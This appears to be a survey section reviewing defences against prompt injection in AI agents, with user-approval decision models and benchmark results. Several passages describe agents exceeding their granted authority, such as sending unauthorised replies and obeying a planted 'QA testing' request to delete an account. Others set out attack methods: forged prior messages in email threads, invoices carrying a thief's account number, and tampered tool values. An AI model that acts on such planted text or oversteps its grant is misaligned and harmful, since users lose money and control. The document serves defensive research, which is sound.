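For each proposed tool call, AgentArmor uses a language model to read the earlier prompts, the tool results and the agent's stated reasoning. The model lists which of these led to the choice of tool and which supplied each argument. If the user asks the agent to send a reminder to everyone attending a meeting, for example, the request leads to the choice of the email tool, and a tool result supplies the addresses.

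A registry assigns levels of confidentiality and integrity to tools and data, where integrity means how far the system can trust something. A value with several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. Ordinary code then lets information flow from *x* to *y* only if

conf(*x*) ≤ conf(*y*) and integ(*x*) ≥ integ(*y*).

The first condition stops secret data from reaching less protected destinations. The second prevents a stranger's text from setting an argument that requires trusted data. If a check fails, AgentArmor rejects the whole task.

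For the invoice, the model should trace the account number to the email. The outcome depends on the integrity level the registry requires for a payment's recipient. A strict level would block every invoice that arrives by email, while a lax one would let the thief's through. The trace could be accurate in both cases, because it identifies where the number came from, not whose account it is. With a request such as "do what the email asks", even the choice of tool depends on the email, and the outcome again depends on the levels somebody has set.

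AgentArmor's model reads untrusted text before any rule applies. An attacker might be able to write an email that triggers an action and makes the model attribute that action to the user's request. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) criticises this exposure and uses a language model only for the few tool calls that simpler checks cannot settle.

Agent-Sentry has the agent report the source of every argument in a tool call and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. A hijacked agent could give a false report, so the system also searches the tool results for the value. A statistical classifier trained on earlier runs estimates the probability that the call is malicious, using 17 features such as the order of the tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise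 leaves it undecided. The classifier never interprets the text of an email, so clever wording cannot mislead it.

Agent-Sentry compares the arguments of undecided calls with a list of values, such as account numbers and recipients, from earlier harmless runs. Under the paper's formula, a value passes if it is on the list or demonstrably appears in a trusted source, although the introductory description requires both. Calls that remain undecided go to a language model. In tests on Sequeira and colleagues' own collection of agent runs, only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. The share rose to 31.0% when they replaced the trained classifier with a set of rules.

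The checking model receives the user's request, the tool call being checked, the sources of that call's arguments, a few earlier calls, and short excerpts from any untrusted text that supplied a value. Tags mark the excerpts as data, and the prompt includes an instruction to treat commands or claims of authority inside them as signs of attack. The model should allow a value that comes from a document's ordinary content and block one that comes from a command.

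Sequeira and colleagues illustrate this with a request to pay a bill from a file. The file contains a new account number, so neither the classifier nor the list is enough to decide whether to allow the payment. The model should allow it if the number is part of the bill itself, and refuse if somebody has added a line such as "use this account instead". They concede that this will not reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

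The list of earlier values could help if the user has paid the plumber before, because it would contain his account number and not the thief's. But Agent-Sentry does not block a payment just because the number is missing from the list. It passes the payment to the language model, and the inputs that Sequeira and colleagues describe do not include the result of the lookup. The model's inputs would therefore not show that the user has never paid this account, which is the best evidence of fraud available. Adding this fact to the inputs, or asking the user about new accounts, looks like an easy improvement.

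Sequeira and colleagues exclude ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several bills. They also consider AgentDojo's requests unrealistically open-ended, and expect real users to supply at least one important detail, such as the account number. Their own dataset includes such requests. An account number makes the check much easier, but Ma and colleagues, who studied how much requests leave open, expected most people to leave details out. Agent-Sentry itself performed worse when harmless actions relied on outside text. It allowed 91.8% to 93.7% of harmless runs by its GitHub and shopping agents, where this is common, compared with 97.0% to 99.4% for the other five agents.

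### Deriving permissions from the request

A system can keep the attacker's text away from the judging model by deciding what to permit before the agent reads anything. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a design called Conseca that does this. A language model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, some example policies, and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the date and the user's contacts. The model then writes a policy that states, for each tool, whether the agent may use it for this task, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why. Ordinary code checks every call against this policy. If the code rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

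In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and respond to any urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send mail from Alice to addresses at her workplace if the subject contains "urgent". It forbids deleting any mail.

Conseca is the design that the review of 41 defences lists in two categories. One of these is for designs that require users to write policies, which looks like a mistake because a model writes Conseca's policies. Tsai and Bagdasarian chose a model because they think people cannot write a separate policy for every situation. Developers can ask users to approve the policy before the task starts, but they don't have to, and the prototype does not consult users at all. Without Conseca, the review would count one fewer design that relies on people.

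Untrusted text can reach Conseca's model only if the developer has misjudged what to trust, which is easy to do. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can be long enough to contain instructions. Their prototype trusts file names, so a sender who could choose the name of a saved attachment might be able to influence the policy.

The researchers tested the Conseca prototype with a planted email in which a colleague asks for all messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had told it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 ordinary tasks with Conseca, compared with 14.0 without any policy and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. These results are preliminary and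 cover only one kind of planted message.

The one task that allowed forwarding also shows what happens when a request is vague. If the user tells the agent to do what an email asks, the model has to write a policy for an email it hasn't seen. Invoices pose a similar difficulty. If the model allows payments to any account, the thief might get the money, but if it forbids payments, the plumber won't be paid either. The developer could help by including the user's saved payees in the trusted context, so that the policy could name the plumber's known account.

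Conseca also checks each call separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes how a hijacked agent could predict what the policy allows and reach a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise the general problem, noting that sending one email may be harmless but flooding an inbox is not.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes narrower permissions than those in OAuth, the usual way for websites to give other programs access to a user's account. OAuth lets a bank ask whether an agent may make transfers, but not whether it may transfer 100 dollars to Bob. The proposed alternative, PAuth, treats the user's request as permission for exactly the operations it implies, and each website works out those operations for itself.

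Suppose a user has a credit card with Citi and an account with Chase, and asks the agent to pay a quarter of the card balance from the account if the balance is above 1,000 dollars. Chase receives the request with the user's digital signature. Its language model translates the request into a short program, from which ordinary code derives the transfer that Chase should expect:

transfer(*user's account*, *Citi card*, *balance* / 4), if *balance* > 1000.

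Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a $300 payment to the card. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user.

The language model does its work once, before the agent acts, and reads only the request and the tool descriptions, so text in an email cannot influence it. If the model repeatedly writes a program that breaks the rules on what such programs may contain, the website authorises nothing automatically. The user loses some privacy, because every website involved can read the whole request, including parts that concern other companies.

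On a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built, PAuth accepted all 100 harmless tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls, where a call counted as blocked if PAuth asked the user. Sharma and colleagues assume that requests are unambiguous. For vague ones, they suggest that the agent restate the task and have the user confirm it.

PAuth cannot predict an account number that the agent has to find by reading an invoice. It puts a placeholder that matches no actual value in the expected call, so the bank would ask the user to approve the payment. Alternatively, the agent could read the invoice first and add the account number to the request, which the user would then confirm and sign. Sharma and colleagues argue that users cannot realistically verify a stream of tool calls, and PAuth spares them many of these approvals. But with either approach to the invoice, the user would still have to approve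 the plumber's account number and may have nothing to compare it with.

### Why paying the wrong account can look right

Two mailboxes could be identical except for the account number on a plumber's invoice, which is the plumber's in one and a thief's in the other. The user types the same request in both cases, and the agent finds the invoice and copies the number. Both payments appear to serve the request, both use a number from an email, and both fit a policy that someone wrote without knowing the number. A check that has no information about who owns the accounts has no basis for treating the payments differently, so it can only allow both, block both or refer both to the user. A more capable model would not help, because the missing fact is not in anything it reads.

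Which of these results occurs for a plumber the user has never paid before depends on the design. The entries follow from how each system works, and nobody appears to have run all six on this case.

| Design | What the language model reads | Likely result, whoever owns the account |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | The request, the agent's steps and the tool results | Pays |
| MELON | The tool results, without the request in the masked run | Stops if the invoice asks for payment, and otherwise pays |
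| AgentArmor | The request, the agent's steps and the tool results | Pays or stops, depending on the integrity level set for recipients |
| Agent-Sentry | For undecided calls, the request and short excerpts from the tool results | Usually pays if the number is in the ordinary text of the invoice |
| Conseca | The request and trusted context | Pays or refuses, depending on the policy |
| PAuth | The request and the tool descriptions | Asks the user |

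All six designs have some way to catch a hidden command to forward the user's passwords. They are much weaker when the attacker wants the same kind of action as the user and changes only a detail that the user did not specify.

These systems could distinguish the two payments if they had a record of the plumber's real account number. Agent-Sentry could find it in its list of earlier values, Conseca in the saved payees, and Task Shield and PAuth in the request, if the user had typed it there.

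## Arguments about who can know the user's intent

Automated checks cannot tell whether an account number belongs to the plumber or the thief if nothing they read contains the answer. In 2026 several researchers argued that gaps of this kind are hard or impossible to close, and some concluded that users must take part in security decisions. Their arguments support the narrower conclusion that users know some of the missing facts, and are worth asking when they are likely to know the relevant one and enough is at stake.

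### The case for involving users

In their position paper of May 2026, Wang and colleagues argue that agents cannot be secure without human participation, and give five reasons. Four concern what users and models can know. The other is that the makers of 21 products all chose to involve users. That choice shows what companies were willing to ship, but it is little evidence of who judges better.

Wang and colleagues first point out that an automated check judges an agent's actions against the user's request, so a vague request such as "fix this bug" makes every judgement based on it imprecise. Rules written by users have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues concede that nobody can list in advance every permission an agent will need, because new subgoals come up as it works, and they doubt that fixed rules can settle whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project. Someone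 who leaves the account number out of a request will probably leave it out of a policy too. An imprecise request can still be clear enough for many decisions. "Pay the plumber's invoice" doesn't specify an account, but it plainly doesn't cover sending anyone the user's passwords.

Their next premise is that some ambiguity cannot be resolved without the user. They cite research by Malaviya and colleagues in which the right answer to a question depended on who was asking and why, and experiments in which coding agents did better when they could ask questions. This premise is the hardest to answer because a more capable model would not help. If the user is disputing the plumber's work and has told nobody, no model can learn this by reading his mail.

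However, a record of past dealings can supply some of the context that the user would otherwise have to explain, though how much depends on the model. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* describes 300 scenarios in which a user lets an agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, without listing what is excluded, and the colleague then asks for something outside that scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests when it had no history, but 7.0% when it had seen the colleague's earlier, legitimate requests. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 fell less, from 32.2% and 36.2% to about 24% each.

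Wang and colleagues also argue that a judging model can be attacked, because a planted email that misleads the agent may mislead the model that checks the agent too. This is a fair criticism of designs like Task Shield, whose judge reads tool results. But a designer can keep untrusted text away from the judge. In Conseca and PAuth, a model sets the permissions before the agent reads anything. Anthropic takes a similar precaution in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a model allows or blocks actions. It removes tool outputs and the agent's messages from the record, so the judging model sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. An attacker's words can still reach the judge if the agent copies them into a call, but the attacker has much less opportunity to persuade it.

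A judge shielded from the invoice cannot detect anything odd in it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the model may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or context is missing.

Wang and colleagues consider restricting what a judge reads and decides, but argue that such judges work only on narrow, structured tasks. Their evidence is a study by Huang and colleagues, which found that models fine-tuned as judges lost accuracy outside their training material. Huang and colleagues concluded that these models are not a general substitute for GPT-4, so their study is weak evidence against using a general model as the judge. Users can also be deceived, and a false invoice that fools a model may well fool them.

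The fourth premise is that direct expression removes a step of inference. If the user writes a rule that the agent may read only files in the project folder, a program can check every file access with certainty. A model deciding whether reading the system's password file is "relevant" to fixing a web app has to guess. Wang and colleagues are right about enforcement, but the rule may not match what the user wants. It would let the agent read a private key left in the project folder, and it would stop it from reading a settings file that it needs from elsewhere. The user still has to work out which files the task requires before the work starts.

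Approvals have a different weakness, because a user can know her goal without knowing what a command does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the deletion code was written for. Each combination is equally likely, and the payoffs of running the code are as follows.

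| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best strategy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking, since the worst outcome there is mild, and asks only about the newer code. Asking every time is therefore a mistake in this game, even though the user is perfectly rational and knows exactly what she wants.

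The result depends on the user not knowing which code she is approving. Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. An approval window that stated which version the code was for would therefore solve the problem. Real commands are harder to summarise than this example, and a summary only helps if the user understands it.

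Users can also state a limit and let a model apply it. In another experiment in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, a colleague's email contained one request that the agent was authorised to carry out and another that required writing to an outsider without permission. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added one sentence in plain English saying that external messages needed their sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This result supports Wang and colleagues' view that direct expression is valuable, but it does not support having users judge each action.

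Wang and colleagues expect critics to say that better models will soon make people unnecessary. They reply that two of their reasons, that some ambiguity is irreducible and that the judge can be attacked, do not depend on how capable models are. This reply holds for ambiguity, but it holds for attacks on the judge only if the judge has to read what the attacker wrote.

### Whether a model can see what the user has granted

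Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, approach the question through authority. Harmful text, they argue, is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it. The harm in an action lies in the relation between the authority the action uses and the authority the user granted. If auth(*a*) is what action *a* uses and *A* is what the user granted, the agent has overstepped when

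auth(*a*) ⊄ *A*.

A command to delete user account 7731 looks the same whether or not anyone authorised it. An agent may also finish a task using either a tool limited to one folder or a tool that can reach the whole account. A test that records only whether the agent complied or refused would score both choices the same, although an agent that used the broader tool may have exceeded its authority.

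This proves that nobody can judge authority from the action alone. Siu and colleagues reached the same conclusion by finding innocent uses for 45 attack goals. Li and Zhao go further and claim that training cannot make a model respect authority, because the grant of authority is missing from the model's input as well as from the action. This claim is doubtful because an agent's input includes the user's request, which is usually where the user grants authority, however incompletely. Li and Zhao's opening example also counts against the claim. In it, a retrieved document contains a request to delete the account as part of "QA testing". A model trained to resist attacks obeyed in 78% of such cases, while the untrained base model refused, so the text evidently contained some basis for refusing.

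The example is better evidence for their other claim, that safety training can make a model less safe. The figures for both claims come from three earlier studies that Li and Zhao co-wrote, so independent replication would be useful.

Li and Zhao would put the decision outside the model, in a program that has a record of what the user granted. The program would compare each action with the grant, *A*, and then allow the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. But someone has to specify *A*, and they list this first among their open problems. It will have gaps if the user writes it, and having a model infer it from the request would make the model the intent aligner again.

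### When a wanted and an unwanted action look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* contains a short proof that some errors are unavoidable. Take two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same information. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has arranged things so that it only seems so. Let π be the probability that the agent acts on this information. Since it cannot tell the situations apart, π is the same in both. The chance of carrying out the attack is π and the chance of blocking the appropriate action is 1 − π, so

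π + (1 − π) = 1.

Making one error less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount, and at least one of them has a probability of one half or more. One such pair is two mailboxes that differ only in whose account number is on the plumber's invoice.

The proof is conditional, as the paper's appendix states. It does not show that such pairs exist in every system, and the theorem would not apply to a pair if a reliable check could tell the two situations apart. The paper suggests digital signatures, outside records and consulting the user as such checks. The word "always" in its title, softened by "may", therefore depends on a further, informal argument that attackers can invent unlimited contexts while each check covers only some of them.

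The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to language models, so a person who sees only what the agent sees faces the same trade-off. Consulting the user therefore helps only when the user knows something the agent doesn't, and the user often knows no more than the agent about the account number.

In the paper's email experiment, the user does have the missing fact. The researchers reused the paired emails from their tests of Meta's injection filters. One email in each pair falsely claims that the recipient's assistant already has permission to reply. The neutral email doesn't claim this, though it may say that an automated reply would be fine. The prompt for generating the emails required false claims that would fool a careful human reader, but the recipient knows whether he gave that permission.

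The researchers gave each email to agents under two sets of instructions. Some users asked only for a summary, so the agent should not have replied, while others asked the agent to send replies.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false claim of permission | Replies requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% sent a reply | 54.0% | Over 97% |
| SecAlign 70B, trained to resist injections | 85.1% | 88.2% | Over 99% |

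The false claim made only a small difference. Both models often replied when the user had asked for a summary, even when nobody had tried to deceive them, and the model with safety training did so more often. These two models were poor at respecting the limits of a request, but they are variants of one system, and the results do not measure how well a separate judge would do.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in only 0.67% of 150 scenarios when tested with the ordinary emails. The researchers then had a second model rewrite the emails after each failed attempt, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, and 96.7% of the scenarios ended in a reply that the user had not authorised. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user in the thread, which the agent treated as a real instruction. Asking the user would help a good deal here, because he would probably recognise words he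 never wrote. A program could also look for the message in his sent mail.

### When it pays to ask

Weighing how much a question helps against its drawbacks requires six quantities. The values below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the action is unwanted | 1% or 0.1% |
| *L* | Loss if an unwanted action goes ahead | 500 dollars |
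| *h* | Chance that the user, when asked, catches an unwanted action | 0.7 |
| *c* | Cost of interrupting the user | 0.50 dollars |
| *f* | Chance that the user wrongly refuses a wanted action | 0.02 |
| *V* | Value of a wanted action | 5 dollars |

If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*.

If it asks, the user stops a share *h* of the unwanted actions but also a share *f* of the wanted ones, and the question itself costs *c*. The expected value is then

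(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *p*(1 − *h*)*L* − *c*.

Subtracting the first from the second shows that asking is better than acting when

*h* · *p* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *V*.

The left side is the loss the question is expected to prevent. The right side is the loss from the interruption plus the expected loss from a mistaken refusal.

A question costs about 0.60 dollars. At *p* = 1%, it prevents an expected loss of 3.50 dollars, so the agent should ask. At *p* = 0.1%, it prevents an expected loss of only 0.35 dollars, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Asking at that rate would not be worthwhile even if the user caught every unwanted action, because the expected saving would be only 0.50 dollars. If approval fatigue reduces *h* to 0.1, a question at *p* = 1% also prevents an expected loss of only 0.50 dollars, so the agent should no longer ask there either.

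This doesn't mean the agent should act. The agent can also refuse without asking, which has a value of zero if the only consequence is that the action doesn't happen.

| Case | Act | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1%, attentive user (*h* = 0.7) | −0.05 | 2.85 | 0 |
| *p* = 0.1%, attentive user (*h* = 0.7) | 4.50 | 4.25 | 0 |
| *p* = 1%, tired user (*h* = 0.1) | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0 |

With the attentive user, the agent should act when *p* is below about 0.17%, ask when it is between 0.17% and 2.8%, and refuse when it is higher. With the tired user, asking is never the best choice. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only if the user catches at least 12% of unwanted actions. Refusing is often more harmful than the table assumes, as when a user loses a deposit because a payment stopped halfway.

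*h* depends on what the user knows as well as how tired he is. When an account number is unfamiliar, *h* is close to zero unless the approval window gives him a reason to phone the plumber. That call would raise *c*.

The rule treats each question separately, which understates the harm a question can do, because every additional request may make the user less attentive to later ones. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which proposes a system for choosing between executing, asking and refusing, cites warnings from older research that frequent confirmation requests lead people to rely too much on automation and to ignore alarms. Wang and colleagues answer that designers can improve the requests. They point to browser security warnings, which many people ignored until researchers simplified the wording and made the warnings less frequent. In terms of the rule, a designer who asks less often and explains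 more is trying to raise *h*.

Approval rates are a poor guide to *h*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. They may approve out of habit, or because most requests are for actions they want. If only one request in a thousand is for an unwanted action, a user who never made a mistake would approve 99.9%. To estimate *h*, a researcher has to know which requests the user should have refused.

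An agent can sometimes find the answer itself instead of asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for a missing piece of information or ask a person whose attention is limited. Once the agent has asked and the person is busy, another search is worthwhile if its cost is less than its chance of success multiplied by the combined cost of the person's answer and the wait for it. In one worked example, the agent stops searching after five failed searches. For the plumber's invoice, this suggests looking for earlier invoices and payments before disturbing the user, and showing him the results if they don't settle the matter.

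### Earlier models of the same decision

The idea of choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing is much older than language-model agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this and compared it with two cutoffs. It did nothing if the probability was below the lower cutoff, asked the user if it was between the two, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment if it was above the higher one.

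Horvitz derived the cutoffs from expected utility. If *G* is the user's goal and *E* the evidence from the email, the expected utility of acting is

*p*(*G*|*E*) · *u*(act, *G*) + [1 − *p*(*G*|*E*)] · *u*(act, not *G*).

Similar expressions give the value of asking and of doing nothing, and the cutoffs lie where two of these values are equal. *p*(*G*|*E*) is the chance that the user wants the action, so it corresponds to 1 − *p* in the rule above. Horvitz also lets the cutoffs vary with circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more of a nuisance to someone deep in other work, so the program should be surer before opening it.

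Horvitz includes whatever follows from a question in its utility and gives no separate probability that the user will answer wrongly. A scheduling assistant could do little damage, but for payments the chance of a wrong answer matters a great deal, so the rule needs *h* and *f*. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to language-model agents, weighing the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it.

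The user's mistakes are central to a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The action is worth *U* to the person, but the robot is unsure of *U*. If π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

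The last term is the value of the robot's best choice without the person, which is either to act or to switch off. If the person is rational and allows the action exactly when it is good for her, Δ is never negative, so the robot loses nothing by waiting for her decision and gains whenever it might have been wrong.

The rule for asking is a simple case of this formula. Suppose *U* is either *V* or −*L*, and that the person allows wanted actions with probability 1 − *f* and unwanted ones with probability 1 − *h*. When acting is better than switching off, the formula becomes

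Δ = *h* · *p* · *L* − (1 − *p*) · *f* · *V*,

which is the same rule without the cost of the interruption. Garber and colleagues point out that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if the person's feedback is free.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the person make mistakes, and waiting becomes less valuable. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

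Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*),

where π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth most when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow what is good for her. An agent should therefore defer because the person is likely to choose well, and her knowledge of her own wishes is only part of that.

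Under their model, people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, which is probably too optimistic for approval requests. A tired user who clicks "allow" on every window will approve a 5,000-dollar payment as readily as a 5-dollar one, and a thief will try to make the large payment look routine.

### Why most warnings are false

An automated checker can reduce the number of approvals a user has to give by asking only about suspicious actions. How well this works depends heavily on how rare unwanted actions are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are unwanted, and that the checker catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It flags 9 unwanted actions and about 100 wanted ones. Only about one warning in twelve is correct, although the checker classifies about 99% of all actions correctly.

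The checker still helps, because about 8% of the actions put to the user are unwanted, compared with 0.1% without it. With the attentive user and the other values above, total losses in dollars over 10,000 actions would be roughly as follows.

| Method | Unwanted actions that go ahead | Interruptions | Wanted actions refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ask about every action | 1,500 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
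| Ask about flagged actions | 1,850 | 55 | 10 | 1,915 |
| Refuse flagged actions without asking | 500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |

Asking the user about every action costs more than having no protection, even on the generous assumption that the user's attention never declines. Asking only about flagged actions costs far less. Refusing flagged actions outright costs even less in this example, because wanted actions are worth only 5 dollars each and the user misses three in ten of the unwanted ones. If each wanted action were worth 50 dollars, refusing flagged actions would cost about 5,000 dollars, and asking about them would be better.

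The calculation assumes that the user catches 70% of the unwanted actions that the checker flags. A warning might make him more careful, but after a run of false alarms he may stop taking warnings seriously. He also never sees the unwanted action that the checker missed, which may well be paying the thief's invoice if the invoice looks ordinary.

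## Benchmark tests of language models as judges of intent and authority

A checker that caught 90% of unwanted actions and flagged only 1% of wanted ones would spare users most approvals, but those rates were assumed. Benchmarks provide measurements, though seldom of these two rates. Most report how often attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes, so the reader has to infer how accurate the check was. The scores also depend heavily on the tasks. Several checks stop nearly every standard attack when the user's request specifies what the agent should do, but they do much worse when the agent has to decide what to do from the material it reads.

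### AgentPI and tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Wang and colleagues built AgentPI for their review of 41 defences because existing benchmarks lacked tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what a tool returns. If the user's request already determines every step, a check can ignore everything the agent reads and still score well. All 200 AgentPI test cases have this dependence, and in each one an attacker has tampered with the tool's result. There are ten cases for each combination of five kinds of task and four settings (banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging).

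Wang and colleagues tested eight defences. Four only change the text the model receives, for example by marking where outside data begins and ends. The others were Task Shield, MELON, Progent and a filter that limits which tools the agent can use. Progent and MELON almost eliminated two of the five kinds of attack but did little against the other three.

| What the user asks the agent to do | What the attacker changes | Attack success with Progent or MELON |
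|---|---|---|
| Use a particular tool next | The tool that the agent calls | Near zero |
| Follow the instructions in a particular document | The instructions, which now go beyond what the user meant to delegate | Near zero |
| Copy a value from a record | The value, such as an amount or an account number | High |
| Act only if a condition holds | Whether the condition seems to hold | High |
| Compare or calculate from data | The conclusion that the agent draws | High |

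The last three rates are not entirely clear. Wang and colleagues write that Progent and MELON brought no significant improvement, but their summary appears to show that attacks on conditions and calculations succeeded less than 50% of the time with defences and more than 70% without. That would be a substantial but inadequate improvement. Each kind of attack has only 40 cases, so a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

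In one banking case, the user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a false entry in the transaction list changes the total. The agent uses the right tool and pays the right person, but sends the wrong amount. As with the plumber's invoice, the payment still looks like the one the user requested.

Some of these attacks should be easier to catch than the plumber's false invoice. In one, the user wants a transfer only if the account holds more than 5,000 dollars. The bank's record shows a balance of 100 dollars, but the same record also contains planted text that contradicts this. A program that read only the balance field would get this right, and a better model might too. The invoice contains no such contradiction. High attack rates on AgentPI therefore don't show that automated checks in general can't make these decisions.

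Wang and colleagues also measured running time and token use. Task Shield took about 3.1 times as long as the unprotected agent, and MELON about 1.9 times as long. Both make additional model calls. Task Shield produced 2.74 times as many output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the unprotected agent, and MELON used 2.13 times as many input tokens. Zhu and colleagues had suggested doing MELON's two runs in parallel, which would add little delay, so MELON's longer running time may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues set up the test.

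All these results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Wang and colleagues chose it because it was cheap and they considered it representative of the state of the art. It no longer was when their review appeared in February 2026.

### How much Progent's result depends on its policy

With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of AgentPI's tasks even when nobody was attacking it. Wang and colleagues conclude that Progent made the agent unusable for complex tasks, and blame coarse refusals. But Progent blocks every call that its policy doesn't allow, so the number of tasks the agent can complete depends on the policy. A policy that allowed everything would let the agent complete as many tasks as an unprotected one, but leave it just as easy to attack. The review does not state which policy Progent enforced on AgentPI, or who wrote it.

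Progent's input was 104% of the baseline and its output 111%, which suggests that its policy was fixed. In the current design by Shi and colleagues, a language model writes the first policy and considers revising it after every tool call, which should add much more text. However, early stops could have offset the text added by extra calls. A fixed policy would suit AgentPI badly, because the user can't know the right next step until the agent has read something.

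Agents protected by Progent also took only 79% as long as the unprotected agent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to refusals that end the task early. By default, however, when Progent blocks a call, it sends the agent a message that gives the reason and instructs it to try another way. Either the test used a different setting, or GPT-4o-mini failed to find another way.

Shi and colleagues' own test on AgentDojo was much more favourable to Progent. They used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies, and they always allowed harmless read-only tools. They also had Progent accept every proposed expansion of a policy, to imitate a user who approves everything. They describe this as the worst case for security, though it is also the best case for utility. Even the first policy, which GPT-4o wrote from the request alone, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5% while maintaining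 utility.

AgentPI differed from this test in its tasks, its model and probably its policy, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the poor result. No users took part, so the result is not evidence about policies that users write. Shi and colleagues' own result shows that a model can write good policies when the request contains enough information.

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes another rule language, in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule could apply whenever the agent makes a payment and require the user's confirmation if the amount is above a limit. The reported recall for model-written rules is 70.96%, so they missed about 29% of the cases they should have caught. This figure is not directly comparable with Progent's 2.5%, because AgentSpec's rules are for unsafe actions whether or not anyone has attacked the agent.

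If a Progent policy is missing a rule, Progent blocks a wanted action, and the user is likely to notice. AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies, so a missing rule can let an unwanted action through unnoticed. Low recall is therefore more serious in a system like AgentSpec.

### The scores on AgentDojo

Task Shield and MELON looked much better when their designers first tested them on AgentDojo. The table compares agents with and without each check, under the most successful fixed attack the researchers tried.

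| Check and model | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | User's tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 69.1% → 73.2% | 50.1% → 69.8% |
| Task Shield, GPT-4o-mini | 27.2% → 2.2% | 68.0% → 68.0% | 49.9% → 54.5% |
| MELON, GPT-4o | 51.0% → 1.0% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 54.1% → 32.9% |
| MELON, o3-mini | 30.4% → 1.8% | 57.7% → 50.5% | 45.0% → 32.1% |

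The second row is the most useful to compare with AgentPI because the model is the same. On AgentDojo, Task Shield stopped nearly all attacks on GPT-4o-mini and didn't reduce the number of harmless tasks completed. On AgentPI, Wang and colleagues found that every defence they tried, including Task Shield, failed against attacks on values, conditions and calculations. A weak model cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the tasks and attacks.

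The results in the last column differ because MELON ends the task when it finds a problem, while Task Shield lets the agent continue. This is why an agent under attack completed more of the user's tasks with Task Shield than without it.

Small differences between the two papers' results mean little. GPT-4o without protection completed 69.1% of the 97 harmless tasks in one paper and 80.4% of the same tasks in the other, a difference of 11 tasks. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once. They say the price of model calls limited them to one benchmark and one family of models.

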